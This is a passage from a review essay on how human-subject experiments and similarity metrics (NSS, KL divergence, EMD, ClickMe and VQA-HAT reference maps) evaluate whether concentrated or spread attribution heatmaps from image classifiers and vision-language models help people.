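| LIME | −1.38 | −13.33* | More concentrated, by Sparseness only |
| Guided Backpropagation | 9.03* | −46.33* | More concentrated |

The last column assumes that Sparseness is the Gini index. Kares and colleagues call three of these results counterintuitive: entropy with Grad-CAM, Sparseness with LIME, and Sparseness with Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that complexity metrics mostly do not match human understanding, and that developers may have to choose between the two. But if the scale is reversed, both Sparseness results fit the idea that concise maps help, and only the Grad-CAM result is still surprising.

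People did better with more spread maps within Grad-CAM, but with more concentrated maps within Guided Backpropagation. Perhaps a broad map helps by covering more of the object, while a map of edges helps by containing less clutter. The data are too limited to establish this, because each coefficient is based on only 12 values of the metric, one for each class, and the models allow for differences between participants but not between classes. If people tend to guess about 75 per cent, their errors will be small for any class on which the network's accuracy is close to 75 per cent. If those classes also contain large objects, their maps may be more spread, and spread will seem to help even if the maps had no effect on people's guesses.

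Several other metrics also had unexpected relationships with performance. Errors were larger for LIME maps with better insertion scores and for Guided Backpropagation maps with better monotonicity. Errors were smaller for Grad-CAM and LIME maps that changed more under small perturbations. Only deletion and the share of weight in the object's box had no significant result in the wrong direction, and each had a significant result in the expected direction for only two of the three methods.

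### Deciding whether a label is right

Two earlier experiments had cast doubt on automatic scores as a guide to usefulness. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked 320 lay people to accept or reject labels from a ResNet-34. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map or an extremal perturbation map, which combined masks covering 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the image. Others saw three similar training photographs from the predicted class, or a map from a program that highlights the most eye-catching object without using the classifier.

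The photographs came from ImageNet or from a collection of 120 dog breeds. A third of them were adversarial images. These are the average percentages of correct decisions:

| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

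On ImageNet, people's performance did not differ significantly between the three kinds of heatmap. On dog breeds, people shown extremal perturbation maps did significantly worse than people shown no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often highlighted a large part of a dog's body without showing which feature distinguishes the breed. A smaller highlight might help if it fell on that feature, but people would still have to know what to look for.

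Participants did not know that two thirds of the labels in the test set were wrong. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent. When the researchers reweighted the results to reflect ordinary ImageNet photographs, an automatic rule based on confidence alone was right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw the label and confidence were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and adding heatmaps raised this to as much as 88.8 per cent. With ordinary dog photographs, people with heatmaps did worse than the automatic rule.

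The map of the eye-catching object is an important control because it contained no information about the classifier. On ImageNet, people did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM, so the task can hardly show whether a faithful map should be concentrated or spread.

Nguyen and colleagues also correlated people's accuracy with three localisation scores: overlap with the object's box, a pass-or-fail version of overlap, and the pointing game. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. The researchers concluded that localisation scores do not necessarily reflect how much a map helps.

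That conclusion is reasonable, but the test was not very sensitive. It used only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so "accuracy" means how often people accepted a correct label. Each method had roughly 30 participants, who each answered 30 questions about a pool of 450 photographs, so only about two people judged each photograph with a given kind of map. An accuracy based on two answers is very noisy, and this noise pushes correlations towards zero.

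The study also provides little evidence about scattered maps. After a pilot study, the researchers dropped plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) because the maps looked too noisy to be useful.

### Learning to anticipate the classifier

A year later, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether people could learn a classifier's rules from its maps. They ran three experiments with 1,150 participants in total, of whom 723 passed the screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and attribution maps, then predicted its output for seven new images. The new images had no maps, so a map could not give away the answer.

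The usefulness score is people's accuracy after training with maps, divided by the accuracy of a group that trained without them, so 1 means no benefit. Asterisks mark methods that were significantly better than no map:

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
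| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM's broad regions were the most useful maps for discovering this. The second distinguished two families of leaves that people could not easily separate by shape, so people had to use details such as veins and edges. The only significant benefits on the leaves came from gradient methods, which produce finer maps. Maps may be more useful when they match the scale of the evidence, but the differences between methods on the leaves were small.

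For the third experiment, Colin and colleagues chose two kinds of fox that the network often confused, and no method helped. They suspect that an attribution map shows where the evidence is but not what the network detects there. If the network uses the ears to identify both foxes, highlighting them doesn't show which ear shape indicates which fox. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A more concentrated map would not supply the missing information. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which recounts these experiments, reaches the same conclusion and calls for information beyond attribution maps.

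Faithfulness, as measured by deletion, did not predict usefulness. Some of the least useful methods in the first two experiments had some of the best deletion scores. This comparison involves only six methods, and deletion may reward speckle that people learn nothing from.

Colin and colleagues also tested whether simpler maps were more useful, measuring complexity by how well a map compresses as a JPEG. The simplest maps were the most useful with huskies and wolves, but the result with leaves was inconclusive. Compression does not measure concentration, though people sometimes have this kind of evidence in mind when they recommend concise maps. A smooth bright area compresses well even if it covers half the image, while scattered dots compress badly even if they cover very little of it. The dots would still score higher for concentration on the Gini index. The result for huskies and wolves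 therefore supports smooth maps, whether or not they are concentrated.

### How far the results hold across tasks

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 experiments and other user studies from 52 publications. Of these studies, 47 compared giving people attribution maps with giving them no explanation. The maps helped in 55 per cent of the 47, did harm in 30 per cent and had no effect in 70 per cent. These percentages add up to more than 100 because one study could find different effects in different conditions. They don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

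Whether maps helped people depended most on the task. Maps often helped people discover that a classifier relied on something it should not, as with the snow behind the huskies, but did not help them understand why it confused classes that look alike. Maps rarely helped people classify images themselves, except in training, where they helped people learn to tell similar categories apart.

The effect of the maps also depended on whether the classifier was right. In tasks about the classifier, maps tended to help when it was wrong, but when people classified the image themselves, maps helped only when the classifier was right. Which map helped most could therefore depend on the share of correct predictions in an experiment, even if each map's extent stayed the same.

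The choice of attribution method affected people's performance less than Müller expected. Of the 38 studies that used more than one version of a map, 47 per cent found some difference in performance. These differences were clearest when people saw only the highlighted part of an image. In several other studies, even badly distorted maps hardly affected performance. For example, people estimated the age of a face as accurately with distorted maps as with normal ones. They presumably already knew where to look but could not work out an age in years from the wrinkles.

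In Kares's study, Grad-CAM helped people most in estimating a classifier's accuracy from a few examples, but nothing in Müller's review suggests that it would keep this advantage in other tasks. If knowing where the evidence is does not help people complete a task, how far the highlight spreads is unlikely to matter either.

Two studies in the review address the extent of highlighting more directly. In 2024, Famiglini and colleagues gave radiologists diagnosing bone fractures either fine maps of detailed features or coarse maps of broad areas. Only the more experienced radiologists were more accurate with the fine maps. Puri and colleagues gave chess players maps that highlighted important positions on the board. One method improved the players' choice of moves, while two others made it worse because they highlighted either too few positions or too many. Both results suggest that people need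 the relevant details rather than the smallest possible highlight. But the fine and coarse maps also differed in resolution, and the chess maps came from different methods.

### Recent and medical studies

Newer studies have larger samples or more realistic tasks, but their comparisons often change something other than how much of the image is highlighted. In an experiment in *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at heatmaps and named the class the model was focusing on. They were more accurate when the researchers applied a correction that removes highlighting for classes not in the picture, such as a sheep in a photograph of a horse and a dog. The correction can make a map more concentrated, but it does so by removing misplaced highlighting. The improvement therefore does not show that narrowing a correct highlight would help.

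In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists examined 912 images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they had already examined the images once by the time they saw the maps. A heatmap on a suspected tumour also shows the radiologist that the network detected something, so part of the gain may come from the network's prediction rather than its explanation. Müller excluded studies of target detection from the review because they could not separate these two effects.

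Radiologists may also treat a map's extent as a warning sign. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors*, a study of ultrasound images, advised them that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap focused beyond the edges of the tumour. This could help them catch a network that relies on irrelevant background. But if the surrounding tissue contains real evidence, the same advice would make them doubt a correct prediction because its map showed all the evidence.

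A narrow highlight carries a different risk because it can miss the relevant area entirely. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people used highlights to help them inspect chocolate for faults. When a highlight was in the wrong place, some stopped searching too early and gave the wrong answer. A broader highlight might have included the real fault but required a longer search. It might also have hidden the fault among irrelevant areas.

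### Why the experiments do not isolate extent

In Kares's experiment, Grad-CAM had the most spread maps by both entropy and the Gini index, and its users did best. This doesn't establish that spread maps are more useful than concentrated ones, because Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation also differ in resolution, in the shapes they highlight, and in their criteria for evidence. Any of these could explain a difference of two percentage points.

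The presentation differed too. Kares and colleagues displayed Grad-CAM maps over a clearly visible photograph, LIME maps over a faint one, and Guided Backpropagation maps with no photograph behind them. All groups also saw the original photograph above the map, but only the Grad-CAM group could see at a glance which part of the object the map highlighted. Kares and colleagues suggest that these differences probably had little effect because the groups were equally satisfied. But equal satisfaction is weak evidence of this, since their main finding is that satisfaction and performance can diverge.

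An experiment that fixed the visible area shows how much the other differences can matter. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023), 24 people saw a word such as "desert", then an image with all but 5 per cent of its area hidden, and decided whether the image matched the word. The visible parts had been selected either by other people or by one of two attribution methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI. XRAI divides the image into regions and scores each one using Integrated Gradients.

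People took 1,104 milliseconds on average with XRAI and 968 with Grad-CAM, although the visible area was always the same size. They made errors in 13.2 per cent of trials with XRAI and 9.5 per cent with Grad-CAM, but this difference narrowly missed significance. They were slower with XRAI for rooms and landscapes, but not for objects such as lighthouses. Across their experiments, Müller and colleagues found that Grad-CAM was easier to interpret for rooms and landscapes, and XRAI for objects.

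Area therefore cannot explain these differences. They must depend on which 5 per cent each method selects and how the pieces fit together. Müller and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people classified images more accurately from connected regions than from scattered pixels. If people do better with one method than another, and the two differ in both area and connectedness, we can't tell which property helped.

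### A cleaner experiment

To isolate the effect of extent, researchers could give people a task with the same map at several softmax temperatures. Every version would need the same background and colour scale, with colours based on the patches' weights rather than their ranks.

Temperature would still change how well the weights match the extent of the evidence. If the classifier relied on one patch, a concentrated map would be more accurate as well as narrower. To separate the effect of narrowness from that of accuracy, researchers could train two classifiers on artificial images with known parts, one that relies on a single part and one that relies on many, and make concentrated and spread maps for both. If people did better with concentrated maps of both classifiers, narrow maps would seem easier to use. If the better map depended on the classifier, the match between the map's extent and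 the evidence would be what matters.

The experiment would need a group without maps and another with maps unrelated to the classifier. It should include correct and wrong predictions, with the results analysed separately for each. It would also need at least two tasks, such as identifying which part of the input the classifier relies on and predicting its confidence when that part is hidden, because a concentrated map might be enough for the first task but misleading for the second.

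Such a study would need more than 100 people per group to reliably detect a two-point difference in accuracy estimates, judging by how much results varied between participants in Kares's experiment. It would also need many photographs, and an analysis that accounts for differences between them, so that a few unusual images could not determine the result.

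## How maps compare with where people look and what they mark

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and each new attribution method needs a new experiment. Many researchers therefore record once where people find the evidence in a set of images, turn these records into reference maps, and score attribution maps by how closely they match. But a reference map can also be concentrated or spread, depending largely on how the researchers made it.

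### Looking, clicking and outlining

An eye tracker records fixations, the points where a person's gaze briefly rests. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) used a collection of 300 images, each viewed for two seconds by 39 people who had no assigned task. People usually make four to six fixations in that time. To turn these points into a map, researchers blur each one into a spot, typically with a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle, or about 35 pixels in this collection. Doubling the blur would spread every human map even though the fixations were the same, much as raising a temperature spreads an attribution map.

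Other methods have people use a mouse to reveal parts of a picture while doing a task. For VQA-HAT, a dataset of human attention maps, people sharpened parts of a blurred picture to answer a question about it. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) presents Clicktionary, a game in which one player uncovers small squares of a picture while a partner, who starts with a blank screen, tries to name the object. Pairs score better if they need fewer squares, so players have a reason to uncover the parts that best identify the object. For a picture of glasses, players uncovered the frame more than the lenses.

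The more efficient pairs also produced more concentrated maps. Linsley and colleagues measured this by kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far above the rest. In one experiment, kurtosis averaged 49.5 for efficient pairs and 34.5 for the others. In another, the averages were 20.3 and 9.7. How widely a human map spreads therefore depends on the players' skill as well as the rules.

A later game, ClickMe, replaced the guessing partner with a neural network. In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) used it to collect 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs from 1,235 people. Players had up to seven seconds to paint the most informative parts of each picture. They nearly always favoured an animal's face, even a snake's. On vehicles, they favoured parts such as wheels, engines and cockpits.

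To test the ClickMe maps, the researchers flashed partly hidden pictures and asked people whether each contained an animal. One group saw parts marked in the maps, and reached its best accuracy with the top 40 per cent of the marked area visible. That was 6 per cent of the image, so the full marked area covered only about 15 per cent. A second group saw the parts that had attracted other people's mouse cursors during free viewing, and reached its best accuracy only when the whole image was visible. ClickMe maps therefore come close to showing which parts of an image are enough for a person to recognise what is in it, at least when the task is as easy as spotting an animal.

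People usually produce broader maps when they outline regions. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, asked ten people to draw around the area most important for recognising an object, or the part without which it would be unrecognisable. These instructions can lead to different outlines when the evidence is redundant, as it is for the "either" classifier, which can use the head or the body.

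The researchers added up the ten drawings, so their maps are brightest where most people agreed. They also cut away everything outside the object to remove accidental marks, so the background can never count as evidence in this benchmark, even if all ten people marked it. An ordinary object outline, as used for intersection over union, covers an even larger area and gives the tail as much weight as the face.

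### How the scores treat narrow and broad maps

Bylinskii and colleagues analysed eight scores for comparing a map with human gaze. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the N fixated points:

NSS = (1/N) Σ_{fixated i} (P_i − μ)/σ

Here P_i is the map's value at point i, and μ and σ are the map's mean and standard deviation. A score of 0 is chance, and higher is better. The correlation score is the ordinary linear correlation between the map and the blurred human map. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence first scales both maps to sum to 1 and then computes

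KL = Σ_i Q_i ln(Q_i/P_i)

where Q is the human map. A lower value is better. Software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Earth mover's distance (EMD), also better when low, is the least total work needed to turn one map into the other, counting the weight moved times the distance.

Suppose an image is a strip of 40 patches, and people looked equally often at the four in the middle. Five attribution maps would get these scores:

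| Attribution map | NSS | Correlation | KL | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same four patches | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the middle two | 2.06 | 0.69 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| The middle two, with 1% of the weight spread over the rest | 2.06 | 0.69 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| The middle eight | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| All 40 equally | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 9.0 |

(NSS and correlation are strictly undefined for a perfectly even map, but the convention is to count it as chance.)

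NSS and correlation give about the same score to a map half as wide as the human one and a map twice as wide. KL penalises the narrow map severely because that map gives no weight to two patches where people looked. Adding a little weight everywhere, too faint to see, reduces the penalty from 17.0 to 3.1, but the narrow map still scores worse than a map with no information. EMD gives the narrow map a better score than the broad one because its weight has to move less far to match the human map. Swapping the human map and the attribution map in the KL formula would penalise the broad map instead.

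The same pattern appears with real gaze. Bylinskii and colleagues erased a random quarter of the brighter pixels from human maps and compared the results with the originals. As a share of the gap between the best possible score and chance, the loss was 2 per cent for EMD, 15 for correlation and 19 for NSS, but 122 for KL, so under KL the damaged maps did worse than an even map. Under KL, one person's gaze also predicts everyone else's worse than an even map does (6.19 against 2.09), although its NSS of 1.65 is well above chance.

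A map can also score higher by highlighting the centre of the image. People tend to look there, and photographers tend to put the subject there. A smooth blob in the centre of every image gets an NSS of 0.92 without using any information about what the image shows.

### What people count as a match

In *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2018) showed participants a photograph, a map of human gaze and two computed maps for each question, and asked which computed map looked more like the human one. Sixteen participants each answered 8,400 questions, giving 134,400 judgements.

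The people choosing between maps said that they mainly compared the brightest and darkest places. They also favoured compact bright regions, clean backgrounds, simple shapes and the right number of regions, and often rated maps poorly if they only traced the borders of objects. The best existing score, a version of the area under the curve that corrects for centre bias, agreed with people's choices 72.8 per cent of the time. KL agreed 42.9 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

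Xia and colleagues equalised the brightness of the maps before showing them, so this does not settle how much concentration people want. Equalising spreads the grey levels as evenly as possible, which hides the effect of temperature much as colouring by rank does. This may also explain why a score based only on order did best. In the group's earlier experiment, which used colour maps without equalising them, people's judgements were closest to NSS, correlation and a measure of overlap. When participants in the later study asked for compactness, they probably meant the shape of the bright regions, not how unequal the weights were.

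Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, tested whether a match with human marks predicts how people rate an explanation. Two hundred people rated Grad-CAM maps of cats and dogs on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with how well each map matched the areas ten other people had marked, but at only 0.27 with how well it matched the object's outline. People had marked the animals' faces more often than the rest of their bodies, so a reference weighted by how often each area was marked probably came closer to what the raters wanted to see.

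Mohseni and colleagues also concluded that raters were harsher on maps that missed part of the object than on maps that included background. This fits Zhao's experiment, where participants were more accepting of overshooting maps. But Mohseni and colleagues based this conclusion on the slopes of two fitted lines, which also depend on how much each kind of error varied. Raters could also be lenient about omissions. No map got an average rating below 3, although several highlighted only one of the animals in the picture.

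Their matching score has its own bias. It is 1 minus the average error over all pixels, so a map gets credit for correctly dark background. On the strip of 40 patches, with bright patches at 1 and dark ones at 0, the map of eight patches and a completely black map would both score 0.9.

### Focused and explorative looking

How much of an image people use as evidence also depends on their task. Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, tracked the eyes of 62 people who first named the object in each of 160 photographs and then explained in writing why the label fitted. For the explanations, participants were asked to imagine a reader who had never come across such objects, such as a very young child.

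The researchers fitted a statistical model to where each person looked and in what order, and found two patterns in both tasks. Focused viewers kept to small regions of the object, while explorative viewers scanned a wider area. People were much more explorative when explaining than when classifying, by about 1.5 standard deviations. This makes sense because people can stop looking once they recognise a lion, but have to find more of its features to teach someone else what one looks like.

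Each pattern had its advantages:

| | Focused | Explorative |
|---|---|---|
| Time to name the object | 945 ms | 1,015 ms |
| Rated usefulness of the explanation for teaching (1 to 7) | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| How often others guessed the object from the explanation alone | 63% | 53% |

Explorative viewers described more of what was visible, which experts thought would help a beginner. Focused viewers relied more on concepts related to the object, which helped people who already knew the category. The groups reflected the viewers' own viewing habits, so the differences in their explanations may have other causes. People who were explorative in one task were not reliably explorative in the other.

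Qi and colleagues then compared the gaze maps with attribution maps for a ResNet-50, made with Grad-CAM, RISE and a version of RISE that corrects for uneven coverage by its random masks. All three kinds of map were most similar to the gaze of explorative people when they were explaining. The researchers suggest that attribution methods, like people who explain, highlight all the relevant features, not just enough of them to decide.

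A simpler possibility is that broad maps resemble broad gaze just because both are broad. One of the two measures was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional to each other. On the strip, an even map has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with gaze on four patches and 0.63 with gaze on 16. The other measure, KL, would also favour the broader gaze. Even a map with no information would therefore seem to explain like an explorative person.

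One useful control was the outline of the object. It matched explorative explainers' gaze better than Grad-CAM did, about as well as RISE, and less well than corrected RISE. So of the three methods, only corrected RISE matched their gaze better than marking the whole object would.

### The temperature test in GLIMPSE

*GLIMPSE* applies this kind of comparison to a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in free text. Its developer, Guanxi Shen, compared its maps with averaged human maps from VQA-HAT. GLIMPSE reached an NSS of 1.014 and a rank correlation of 0.250, while the best earlier method tested reached 0.591 and 0.171.

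Changing one of its temperatures hardly mattered:

| How GLIMPSE combines attention heads | NSS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.2 | 1.012 | 0.248 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.014 | 0.250 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 1.011 | 0.245 |
| Plain average | 0.950 | 0.234 |

This temperature controls a softmax across the attention heads in each layer, not across the patches. The score of head h in this softmax, a_h, is the average attention the head pays to positions where more attention would support the answer. A low temperature therefore favours a few heads, whose maps may be narrow or broad. The result therefore does not show that people's agreement with a map is independent of how concentrated it is.

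The effect may be small because a_h is an average of attention weights, which lies between 0 and 1 and is probably often close to 0. If two heads have values of 0.1 and 0.2, the second gets 62 per cent of the weight at a temperature of 0.2 and 52 per cent at 1.0. If the first head puts 80 per cent of its attention on a dog's face and the second puts 60 per cent there, this change in temperature raises the face's combined share only from 68 to 70 per cent. GLIMPSE then combines the results across layers and across the words of the answer, which can reduce the difference further.

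This does not explain why the plain average did worse. At a temperature of 1.0, no head can have more than 2.7 times the weight of another, so the result should already be fairly close to a plain average. The plain average may have differed in some other way. The differences between the three temperatures are far smaller than the margin of 0.032 that Shen gives for the NSS.

Settings that change how much each layer counts had larger effects. GLIMPSE has a second "temperature" that multiplies a layer's depth instead of dividing it, so a higher value concentrates the weight on the deepest layers. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the NSS to 0.883. Without depth weighting, the NSS fell to −0.210, which is worse than chance.

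Sharpening the finished map with a softmax would be a different test. It would leave the rank correlation unchanged but could change the NSS. GLIMPSE also computes the NSS only at the top 5 per cent of human-attended locations, which can give narrow maps higher scores. On the strip, the top 5 per cent would be two patches. If people had looked slightly more often at the middle two of the four patches, a map of only those two would score 4.36, and a map of all four would score 3.00.

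### When a faithful map should disagree with people

The main objection to all these comparisons is that a model may not use the same evidence as people. When GLIMPSE's model called a men's restroom unisex, its map highlighted the sinks and not the urinal that would have led to the right answer. A map that matched human attention would have hidden the cause of the mistake. A model can also use different evidence when it is right. GLIMPSE's model correctly answered whether people in a boat were rowing forward or backward, and its map highlighted the oars and the splash, while people had attended to the body of the boat.

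Such differences seem to be common. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller and colleagues also gave a ResNet the image fragments they had shown to people. The network and the people largely agreed on which fragments were easy to classify when attribution methods had chosen them, but not when the fragments were chosen by human gaze or by hand. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) found that the maps of networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to agree less with ClickMe. This trade-off remained when the researchers made the maps four or sixteen times coarser, so fine speckle alone cannot explain it. *Sparks of Explainability* reports the same trade-off in two other datasets.

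But low agreement can come from the attribution method as well as the model. For the same network, Linsley and colleagues found a rank correlation with Clicktionary maps of 0.33 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 0.03 for a sensitivity map. Class activation mapping, which required a small change to the network, reached 0.10. The correlation between two halves of the players was 0.88. Shen makes a similar point about an earlier study of vision-language models, which found a correlation of −0.20 with human attention and concluded that the models attend to different regions than people do. Its method searches for sparse masks, and Shen suspects that rewarding scattered pixels caused the poor match. The two studies used different models, so this remains a guess.

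The usual reply to the objection is that human reference maps measure only plausibility. Mohseni and colleagues say their benchmark is not meant to test whether a map is true to the model. Their results still indicate which maps people are likely to accept, but they cannot show that a method highlighted the wrong evidence. In the 2018 version of the benchmark, LIME's maps had a precision of 0.39, so most of what they highlighted lay outside the areas people had marked. The network may have used some of these extra regions, although Mohseni and Ragan call them irrelevant.

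Plausibility and faithfulness can also coincide. Shen ran the deletion and insertion tests on the human maps from VQA-HAT, treating them as explanations of the model. They beat every attribution method, including GLIMPSE, with an insertion score of 0.502 against 0.424 over the first 30 per cent of patches. Perhaps the model mostly used the same evidence as people. The human maps may also have scored well because people mark connected regions, which a model can recognise more easily than scattered patches when the rest of the picture is blurred.

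To find out which, researchers need to measure the two separately. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about medical scans. It scores how much the model's attention overlaps with the areas radiologists marked, then covers each of 256 patches in turn to measure how much the answer depends on it. The overlap score uses only the top tenth of the attention map, so two maps that rank the parts of the scan in the same order get the same score, even if one is concentrated and the other is spread out.
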